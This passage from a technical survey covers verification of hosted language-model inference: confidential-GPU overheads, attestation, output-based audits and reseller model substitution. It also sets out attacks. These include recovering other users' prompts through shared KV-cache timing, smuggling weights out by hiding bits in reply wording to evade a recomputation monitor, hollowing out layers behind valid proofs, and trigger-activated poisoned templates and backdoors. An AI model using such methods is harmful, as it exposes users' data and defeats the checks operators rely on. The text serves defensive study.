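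Each transfer also takes a fixed time to set up, which makes many small transfers much slower than one large one. For every new token, vLLM made six small copies to the GPU, and Yin and Wang found that the average time for each copy rose from 0.03 to 1.39 milliseconds. Together, the six copies add about 8 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 21.5. The measured step took 30.2 milliseconds, so the copies account for nearly all of the slowdown.

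Confidential.ai attributes the slowdown to a different small delay, an extra 12 microseconds each time the processor told the GPU to run a routine. vLLM did this about 185 times per step, which adds 2.2 milliseconds, close to the 2.28 observed with a smaller Qwen model. Step time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, so throughput fell by 2.28/6.79, or 34%. The same delay added to a 20-millisecond step would reduce throughput by only 10%, so busy servers with large batches, whose steps take longer, lose a smaller share.

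Yin and Wang tested the cost of starting GPU routines on their machine and ruled it out as an explanation for the loss. The two teams used different GPUs, models and versions of vLLM, so both could be right about their own servers. They agree that the loss arises between the processor and the GPU, and that software can recover most of it. But the right fix depends on the cause. An operator should record a whole step and submit it to the GPU as one unit if starting routines is the problem, or change when the copies happen if copies are the problem.

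By default, vLLM copies finished tokens out of the GPU while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode the copies block each other, so this overlap only adds delay. When Phala turned it off, throughput in confidential mode rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Without confidential mode, the same server reached 4,522 with the overlap on and 4,153 with it off. An operator could therefore report a loss of 9% or 1%, depending on which of these two results they compare against. The 9% is the fairer figure, since an operator without confidential mode would leave the overlap on.

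The KV cache adds to the traffic when it outgrows the GPU's memory and the server moves part of it to the CPU's memory. In Phala's test of bringing cached text back, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning the overlap off reduced the wait to 413 milliseconds, so most of the increase came from large and small transfers competing for one channel.

Loading a model is another large transfer. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) swapped three models on one H100 and got 45% to 70% more throughput with confidential mode off than with it on. A server that keeps one model loaded avoids this slowdown. The "34x model-load slowdown" that Yin and Wang describe compares two loading programs that both ran in confidential mode. The default program took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, and theirs took 8.4 seconds.

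When a model spans several GPUs, Blackwell also encrypts the traffic between them, which reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 10% to 18% for Confidential.ai. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, so the overall performance loss was smaller for longer answers. With eight GPUs, it was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and between 1% and 4% for answers of 2,048. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

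### What a cached report saves

Collecting and checking an attestation report takes much longer than encrypting a prompt. In *OpenPcc*, Intel's attestation service examines the reports from the processor and the GPU and returns one signed token that covers both. This takes 2.03 seconds, or 3.3 the first time. A client that already has the token needs only 1.53 milliseconds to check it. If N requests share one token, the average cost per request in milliseconds is

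c(N) = 2,032/N + 1.53

| Requests per token | Average attestation cost per request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,034 ms |
| 100 | 21.9 ms |
| 1,000 | 3.6 ms |
| 2,000 | 2.5 ms |

OpenPcc's tokens last five minutes. At the prototype's measured speed, a single stream of requests with 128-token answers completes about 206 requests in that time, so the overhead averages about 11 milliseconds per request. With hundreds of simultaneous users, the overhead would be too small to notice.

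Sharing a token weakens the evidence that it is recent. A token that a gateway gives to many clients can't contain a nonce from each of them, so OpenPcc's clients rely on the token's expiry time and their own clocks. The risk is limited because the token also identifies a public key whose private half exists only in the running VM. If the operator restarts the server with other software, the private key is lost and the old token becomes useless. But a token can remain valid after a change that doesn't involve a restart, such as loading a new adapter or deciding to stop trusting a vLLM version. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this problem for changes the hardware records, but re-attesting more often doesn't help with changes it doesn't record.

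Five minutes seems a reasonable compromise for a busy service. Shortening it to one minute would cut exposure by four minutes but raise the overhead for that single stream to about 51 milliseconds per request. It would also make the service more dependent on Intel, because once a token expires, nobody can start a new session until Intel's service issues another.

### Several customers inside one attested server

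A valid attestation report doesn't show that the attested software keeps customers' data separate from each other's, and on most inference servers that separation depends entirely on the server program.

Serving customers one at a time would waste most of a GPU, so vLLM and SGLang batch requests from many customers into one forward pass. The customers' KV caches share the same GPU memory, and the server program tracks which blocks belong to which request.

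Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, showed that an error in that list can make the model answer one user from another user's data. They used a flaw in vLLM versions before 0.8.0 that lets an attacker run code on the server, and replaced the function that looks up a request's blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. Two simulated users then introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, and both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!". Every GPU routine was genuine and, as with the vLLM image flaw, no digest would have changed.

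Shi and colleagues remove vLLM from the trusted part of the system. Each user's device encrypts the prompt with its own key, and vLLM schedules requests without being able to read them. A separate monitor of 5,600 lines, which can run in a TEE, holds the keys, starts only approved GPU routines and tracks which user owns each region of GPU memory. An attacker who took over vLLM through a malicious image would see only encrypted data. The design reduced throughput by 4% to 10.7%. They don't try to protect the correctness of answers, so the client would have good evidence of privacy but much less evidence of how the server produced the reply.

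### Reading prompts through a shared cache

Customers can also learn about each other even when the software has no flaws. If two prompts begin with the same tokens, the KV cache for those tokens is identical, so vLLM and SGLang can compute it once and reuse it. This saves a lot of computation when thousands of customers use an assistant with the same long system prompt. But a request whose beginning is already cached gets a faster response, and anyone can measure the difference.

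Suppose a client writes "My monthly rent is 940 euros", and an attacker has already worked out the first four words. The attacker sends those words followed by different numbers. SGLang moves requests with a longer cached beginning forward in the queue, so the request with the right number gets its answer first. The attacker adds that number to the known text and starts guessing the next word.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, automated this attack and tested it on Llama2-13B running on one A100 GPU. When the attacker knew the template that an application wraps around its users' text, the attack recovered all or part of that text in 99% of cases. With no prior knowledge, the success rate was 95%. In one example, 60 requests were enough to learn a person's gender, age, weight and height. These were simulations of a single GPU, and a large service that spreads requests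 over many machines would be harder to attack. But the attacker needs only an ordinary customer's access, so running the server in a TEE would not stop the attack.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found commercial services sharing caches in this way. For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, they tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. If the second account got answers faster than it would for new prompts, the two accounts were sharing a cache. The researchers found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated accounts. OpenAI did so for an embedding model but not for the chat model they tested. They didn't try to recover anyone's prompt. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results, so the audit is better evidence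 that the mistake is easy to make than of how services behave now.

The simplest defence gives each customer a separate cache. *Mirage* (2026) notes that this removes the timing differences between users, but also the computation saved when their prompts begin with the same text. Since version 0.9, vLLM has offered a compromise, a request field called `cache_salt`, which *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) lists as a way to isolate caches. Requests share cached text only if their salts match, so a company can limit sharing to its own staff. The salt arrives with each request, like the temperature in the earlier example, so an attestation report can't show that anyone used it. Clients whose encrypted connection ends inside the VM can set the salt themselves.

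A gateway can undo this separation by forwarding all of its customers' requests through one account, so that the provider sees a single customer. In a short summary of the KeyPooling study, Promptfoo reports that customers reused each other's cached text in five gateway set-ups that the researchers had deliberately pooled.

Some operators also spread the KV cache over ordinary memory, disks and other machines. According to *Extending the Chain of Trust into the KV Cache* (Boot Security Mastery Conference, 2026), no current measured boot flow covers those components. The speaker works for a company that sells such a cache, so he has a reason to stress the problem, but the risk is plausible. Someone who altered cached blocks on an unprotected disk could change the model's answers without changing the prompt, weights or software.

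An operator can avoid most of these problems by giving each customer a separate VM and GPU. This is expensive, because every customer needs a full copy of the model and pays for the GPU while it sits idle. Blackwell makes it somewhat more practical for large customers, because the operator can divide the eight GPUs in a B300 server into groups of one, two, four or eight and give each group to a different confidential VM. Yin and Wang ran two such VMs with two GPUs each, and each VM saw only its own GPUs. If an operator puts several customers in one group, they still share a copy of vLLM, and therefore a batch and possibly a cache.

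### Gateways outside the measured boundary

When a gateway ends the client's encrypted connection, even a flawless attestation report from the server behind it does not cover the gateway's software, which reads the prompt first. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 commercial routers, which are gateways that give an application access to several model providers. Some inserted malicious code into the commands a model sent to an agent. Others used login details the researchers planted as bait, and in one case money was transferred out of a researcher's wallet.

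One solution is the second layer of encryption described earlier, which keeps the gateway from reading anything. OpenPcc uses it, so its gateway doesn't need attestation. The load balancer and the relay that hides the client's address also stay outside the boundary. But the gateway then can't use the prompt to choose a machine, such as one that has already cached the beginning of the prompt.

The other solution is to attest the gateway. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) moved the part of a router that handles prompts and replies into a TEE, as a relay of 851 lines of code. They left logins, billing and account selection outside. The client checks the relay's measurement before it sends any text. The relay blocked all four kinds of attack they tried and added about 6 milliseconds per request. This approach suits services that connect to many model providers, because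 those providers don't have to change anything. But the attestation covers only the relay. The provider receives the prompt in readable form, and the client has no evidence about the provider's servers.

An attested gateway can still send a request to a different model from the one the client paid for. Its routing has to change as machines fail and prices change, so an operator can't fix every route in one measured image. The gateway's digest identifies the program that chose the route but not where the request went, so the client also needs a record of that.

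### Reference values for a changing fleet

The verifier's list of accepted measurements has to be updated when the software changes. Shi and colleagues count 7,500 changes to vLLM's source code in one year and 31 published vulnerabilities. An operator who releases a new build every week creates 52 new reference values a year for vLLM alone. Unless somebody reviews each one, the verifier is relying on the operator's word that the build is acceptable.

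When one measurement covers several layers, a verifier needs a reference value for each combination of their versions. Suppose a fleet runs five versions each of the firmware, kernel and launch configuration. TDX reports them in separate fields, so a verifier needs 15 reference values. AMD's launch digest combines firmware and kernel when the machine boots the kernel directly, which gives 25 possible digests, plus five values for the configuration. Separate fields are easier to manage, but a verifier that checks each one independently also accepts untested combinations.

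After a security patch, clients need a policy for when to remove the vulnerable version's digest from the list of accepted digests. A client that removes it immediately will refuse every machine the operator hasn't updated yet, while one that waits will keep sending prompts to servers with a known flaw. OpenPcc's client accepts processors that Intel's service labels "OutOfDate", which keeps the prototype running but would also let through a machine that lacks the fixes for this year's TDX flaws.

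Installing a new measured image means restarting the VM and reloading the weights, which takes nearly five minutes for GPT-OSS-120B with the default loader. Faults are also harder to investigate in confidential mode, because NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling to stop it from leaking data.

If the only code a client has to trust is a small component, such as Shi and colleagues' monitor or Xie and colleagues' relay, the operator can update everything else without changing the digest. But the client then loses evidence about the rest of the stack, including the chat template and the sampler.

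### Models that span several GPUs or machines

A model divided among several GPUs is only as well protected as the least protected of them. The verifier needs a report from every CPU and GPU, along with evidence that they belong to the same group and that the links between them are encrypted. A machine with eight GPUs produces nine reports, and a model spread over four such machines needs 36.

NVIDIA's Hopper H100 and H200 GPUs support confidential computing, as do the Blackwell RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300. *Attestable Audit* (2026) also lists the newer Rubin generation. The host CPU must support TDX or SEV-SNP. On the HGX B200 and B300, up to eight GPUs can work together over encrypted links, which the Hopper generation lacks.

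In these machines, a host program called Fabric Manager sets up the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang point out that the client can verify the processor, each GPU and the general health of the links, but not Fabric Manager or the routes it programmed, which the client has to trust. Since Blackwell encrypts the traffic, a wrong route should deliver only unreadable data.

Confidential mode supports links between machines less well. Large services sometimes use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate answers, and often let network cards read GPU memory directly. Confidential.ai found that confidential mode blocks this direct access, so data must pass through the CPU and the slow encrypted channel. It did not measure how much this would slow such a service. TDISP, a new standard for connecting devices securely to a confidential VM, should allow direct access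 again, but the hardware and drivers Confidential.ai used don't support it yet.

### Who judges the report

Cloud providers often run the verifier for their own machines. Secret Network Foundation (2026) objects that the same provider then both hosts a workload and vouches for it, though it makes this objection while announcing a product that uses Intel's verification service instead.

Intel and NVIDIA both offer to assess reports instead. Each company's service can assess both the processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Neither company runs the inference service, so neither gains directly from hiding an operator's changes, but each has an interest in the result because it sells hardware it assesses. Intel's service gave its best rating to the server from which Chuang and colleagues had extracted a key. Using an outside appraiser helps a client who fears a dishonest cloud administrator, but it doesn't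 help a client who doubts the chip.

Intel also can't tell whether a vLLM digest is the right one. It applies a policy that someone else wrote, and Secret Network's product uses the platform company's policy by default. Customers and auditors can add their own policies and receive a separate signed result for each, which is more useful than only changing the appraiser. The most cautious clients can check the raw reports themselves if they are willing to track certificates, revoked keys and firmware versions.

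The client still depends on the cloud provider, whoever signs the attestation verdict. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes confidential computing in the cloud as a joint product of hardware makers and cloud companies, because the cloud company has to physically secure the data center. The client also depends on the provider for any virtual TPM that runs outside the confidential VM. Intel can confirm that the processor and the VM's firmware are genuine, but its signature doesn't make a virtual TPM's values more trustworthy unless the virtual TPM runs inside a TEE and the processor measured its code.

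## Checking the service from its outputs

A client who doubts the chip, or the company that vouches for it, can also examine the server's answers. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, define the property such a client cares about, which they call service integrity. If M* is the model the client contracted for and S is the service that answers, then for every request x

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

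where D is the distance between the two distributions of possible answers and ε is a small tolerance. Nobody can test every x, so a checker normally has to settle for a sample.

### Comparing two collections of answers

At a temperature above zero, an honest server gives varying answers to the same prompt, so comparing one answer with another shows little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections instead, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the published weights. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how much more the answers resemble each other within each collection than across the two:

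MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are reference answers, b and b′ are the service's answers to the same prompt, E is the average, and k is the number of positions where two answers have the same token.

In the rental example, the answers are one word long and the operator added 2 to the score of "oui". Two answers from the honest server match with probability 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090² = 0.510. Two from the altered server match with probability 0.565, and one from each with probability 0.348. The MMD is therefore 0.510 + 0.565 − 2 × 0.348 = 0.379. It would be zero if the operator had changed nothing.

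An MMD estimated from a limited number of answers is rarely exactly zero, so the test needs a threshold. In simulations, Gao and colleagues set it by drawing both collections from the reference weights 1,000 times and computing the MMD each time. They rejected a service if its MMD was higher than about 95% of those values.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations were coarser number formats and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text. The test was poor at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but few clients would mind that difference. It detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time.

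The provider doesn't have to cooperate or know about the test. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints at nine companies, for less than $1 per audit, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Lower-precision weights or a bug in the sampler could cause such differences, so the result doesn't show dishonesty. One of the three authors co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses this.

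*AgentProv* (2026) uses the same statistic for agents. It compares which tool a model chooses in a set of fixed situations, so each output is a choice from a short list instead of free text.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

OpenAI and Google don't sell access to their models in every country, and resellers serve the countries they leave out. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to a named model without documenting where they send the requests. They started from the published code of papers at two 2024 conferences and found 17 such services in 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

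In late 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used model equality testing and LLMmap, a program that sends chosen questions and finds the closest match among its reference models. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. On three more, LLMmap's closest match was the right model but was unusually distant. Model equality testing rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons with the official services.

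Zhang and colleagues also tested both methods on six endpoints whose true models they knew. LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions and raised false alarms in 3% of honest cases. Model equality testing missed 18.67% of substitutions and raised false alarms in 4.67% of honest cases. Error rates this low can hardly explain 11 failures out of 24.

Which models the resellers were running is less certain. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. A real swap should have reduced it much more. On another service, the model sold as GPT-5-mini most resembled GPT-5, and a reseller would gain little by replacing a small model with a larger one. LLMmap can only match a service to models in its database, so some of these matches may be wrong and simply the closest available.

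Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check on all three services, but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money, which a weight hash would also fail to detect. The audit covers only three resellers, so it shows that substitution probably happens in this market, but it is weak evidence about the other 14 services and no evidence about large cloud providers.

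### Fingerprints of the network's internal state

A cooperating provider can supply evidence beyond the text it returns. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the server records a fingerprint of the numbers inside the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer produces 4,096 numbers for each token. Every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest, because rounding disturbs large numbers less, and encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial through all 128 points. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full set of numbers for 32 tokens.

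The checker needs its own copy of the weights. It runs the prompt and the finished answer through the network in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the answer, and compares the resulting numbers with the fingerprint.

The numbers seldom all match, because different GPUs and routines add in different orders. Ong and colleagues measured how far honest runs differed and set the limit above that. Among honest runs, at most 28 of the 128 values had a different exponent, the part of a stored number that fixes its rough size. At least 67 differed when the model was given a hidden instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when another model was used, so a limit of 38 separated all the honest runs from the altered ones.

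It is much harder to set a limit that catches subtler changes. Ong and colleagues say they might reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit computation only if the checker uses the same hardware and attention routine as the server. They also expect small prompt edits and light retraining to be hard to detect.

A bigger gap is that the fingerprint does not cover the sampler. Suppose the operator again adds 2 to the score of "oui". The checker runs the text containing "oui" through the genuine weights and gets the same fingerprint as the server, because the server's network did the same arithmetic. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that a provider could write any text and compute a valid fingerprint afterwards.

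### Recomputing answers with the same random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by fixing the randomness. vLLM's sampler adds a random number to each token's score and chooses the token with the highest total. A single starting number, the seed, determines all the random numbers, so a checker with the weights and the seed can work out which token the server should have chosen. For a token i with score z(i) and random number g(i), at temperature T, the total is

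t(i) = z(i) + T·g(i)

The checker records the gap between the highest total and the total of the token the server returned.

In the rental example, suppose the seed gives 0.31 for "non", 0.64 for "oui" and −0.20 for "cela". At a temperature of 1, the totals are 2.31, 1.64 and −0.20, so an unaltered server answers "non". The altered server adds 2 to "oui", which brings its total to 3.64, and answers "oui". The checker records a gap of 2.31 − 1.64 = 0.67. The alteration raises the probability of "oui" from 0.245 to 0.705, so it changes the answer in 46% of draws, and five requests with different seeds would have about a 95% chance of exposing it.

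An honest server will also sometimes disagree with the checker. If rounding moves each score by at most 0.01, the two machines can choose different tokens when the top two totals are within 0.02, so the checker should ignore gaps that small. Real servers don't have such a clear limit on rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers.

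They therefore set the threshold empirically, by running the approved configuration on trusted machines and averaging the gaps over batches of tokens. They flag a server if its average falls outside the range measured on those machines. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300-token batches, the average gap was larger for a model with 4-bit weights than for the approved configuration more than 99.9% of the time.

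The honest range widens as the checker accepts more kinds of hardware. When the researchers pooled honest runs of Qwen3-30B on two types of GPU, they had trouble detecting a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The method did much better when the server and checker used the same type of GPU.

Checking outputs from ordinary sampling requires the provider to share the seed and the details of its sampler. At temperature zero, sampling uses no random numbers, so anyone with a copy of an open model can already spot-check a service that runs it.

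*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses recomputation to protect the model's owner from weight theft. An intruder who controls an inference server could smuggle the weights out by hiding a few bits in the wording of each reply. In the proposed defence, a log records every request, reply and seed, and an isolated server recomputes a secret random sample of the replies. To avoid detection, the intruder can only choose among tokens that normal rounding differences could have produced.

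This leaves very little room to hide data. A free choice among the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary carries about 17 bits (log₂ 128,256). In the paper's simplified model, rounding leaves a choice of two tokens at about 2% of positions, which allows 0.02 bits per token, or about 1/850 as much. The bound measured with Qwen3-30B is looser. The intruder could use less than 0.5% of the channel, so stealing a one-terabyte model through one terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

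The paper reports its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. The higher rate could mean a hundred times as many false alarms. In the Qwen3 test, about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens received the worst possible score, so Rinberg and colleagues also use a token's rank among the raw scores as a signal.

### Proofs about private weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify an output without having the weights or rerunning the model. The provider publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights, which binds the provider to those weights without revealing them. For each request, the provider can then prove, without a hardware key, that a model with that architecture and the committed weights produces that output from that prompt.

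Such proofs are still far too slow for everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needs 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, and that a 2025 system needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At 803 seconds per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove. Ong and colleagues list the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, but in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, Gong, Liu and Li (2026) also describe zkLLM as generating a proof in under 15 minutes. They add that a provider could answer immediately and prove only the requests an auditor later selects.

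Gong and colleagues' main point is that a valid proof doesn't show how much computation the provider did. Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, adds two terms to its input X:

X′ = X + H·W_O + F·W_2

H and F are intermediate results, and W_O and W_2 are matrices of weights. If the provider sets both matrices to zero, the layer returns X unchanged. The provider could then advertise a model with 80 layers, zero both matrices in 60 of them, and compute only the other 20 when it answers. The advertised parameter count and every proof would still be correct.

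The proof system still works, because the answer follows from the committed weights. The client was wrong to assume that a large declared model does a large model's work. The attack needs private weights, so it fails if the client can compare the commitment with a published model. A digest of private weights in an attestation report has the same limitation.

### Signed records of requests

A gateway can change a request before any of these methods apply. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that the service sign a record tying each answer to the request it received. The client computes a digest of the request it sent and compares it with the digest in the record. If a gateway raised the temperature from 1 to 2, the digests will differ. The client can also have the record cover fields it left out, so that a gateway can't add one unnoticed.

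For an answer that arrives in pieces, the record uses another version of the extend rule:

chain(i) = H(chain(i − 1) || H(piece i))

The chain starts from the request's digest, and its final value changes if anyone drops, inserts or reorders a piece. The digest of each piece also covers that piece's position. Gateways that legitimately rewrite a request can add signed receipts for their changes.

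The provider has to add the signing code, and the client has to trust whoever holds the signing key. Guan states that a signed record doesn't prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt added by the service. A dishonest reseller could sign accurate records of requests that it answered with the wrong model.

### Rare triggers and approved components

A poisoned chat template like the one Fogel and colleagues built is hard to detect by sampling because it changes nothing unless the prompt contains the trigger phrase. If one request in 100,000 contains the phrase, the chance that at least one of 25 test prompts does is about 0.025%.

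Recomputing real traffic works better because the victims' own requests contain the trigger. If the checker recomputes a random 1% of replies, and n of all the replies are triggered, it misses every triggered reply with probability 0.99ⁿ. The chance of missing them all is 37% for 100 triggered replies and 5% for 300, but 99% for an attack on a single reply. The checker must also use the developer's template, because with the poisoned one it would reproduce the wrong answer and accept it.

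If attestation checks the template against the developer's version, the first report reveals the change before anyone types the trigger. If the operator instead approved the poisoned template, checking the output is the only remaining way to detect it.

The table assumes that the measurements cover every component the server loads.

| Problem | Model equality testing | Recomputation with a shared seed | Attestation |
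|---|---|---|---|
| Operator switches to 4-bit weights | Usually detected | Detected within about 300 tokens | Detected |
| Template with a rare trigger, not approved | Missed without the trigger | Detected if the sample includes a triggered reply | Detected |
| Approved package that edits the scores | Detected if the test prompts bring it out | Detected if the checker doesn't run the package | Missed |
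| Attacker edits the scores in memory | Detected if the test prompts bring it out | Detected if the sample includes an edited reply | Missed |
| Unapproved code copies prompts to an outsider | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Backdoor in the published weights | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Output checks can't protect privacy, because a server can leak a prompt and still answer it correctly (see the row on copied prompts). In the last row, the checker's weights contain the same backdoor as the server's, so their outputs match even when a prompt triggers the backdoor.

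Recomputation is most useful for catching flaws in approved components when the checker runs different software. For example, the compiler backdoor from Chen and colleagues' experiment has no effect in an uncompiled copy of the model, so the copy's output would differ from the server's on an input that triggers the backdoor. But different software produces more rounding differences, so the checker has to accept a wider range of answers. A checker with the same GPU, compiler and libraries can accept a narrower range but shares their flaws.

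### Using attestation and output checks together

An operator that recognises an auditor's account or test prompts can send those requests to a server running the advertised model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. A reseller can also change models the week after an audit. Attestation makes both harder. If other clients connect only to servers with the same measurements as the one the auditor tested, the auditor's results largely apply to their connections too. The results don't cover anything that changed in memory after start-up.

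Output checks don't depend on the processor's signing key. An operator who had extracted a key, as Chuang and colleagues did, could run a cheaper model and forge a report that passes verification, but the model's answers would still differ from the reference.

If the confidential VM generates the key that signs its records and includes the public key in its attestation report, a signed record shows the client which attested program received its request and what temperature the request contained. The launch measurements alone can't show that temperature.

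The recomputing server needs protection too. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised it or altered the log. The server's owner can enforce this with access controls, but an outside client would need evidence, and attestation of the server could supply some. Because the server handles only a sample of the traffic and doesn't need to be fast, its operator could use simpler software that changes less often.

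For a private model, all of this depends on the provider. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider on their own. They can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service, or the official service's answers with its earlier ones. Neither comparison shows that the official service ever ran the advertised model.
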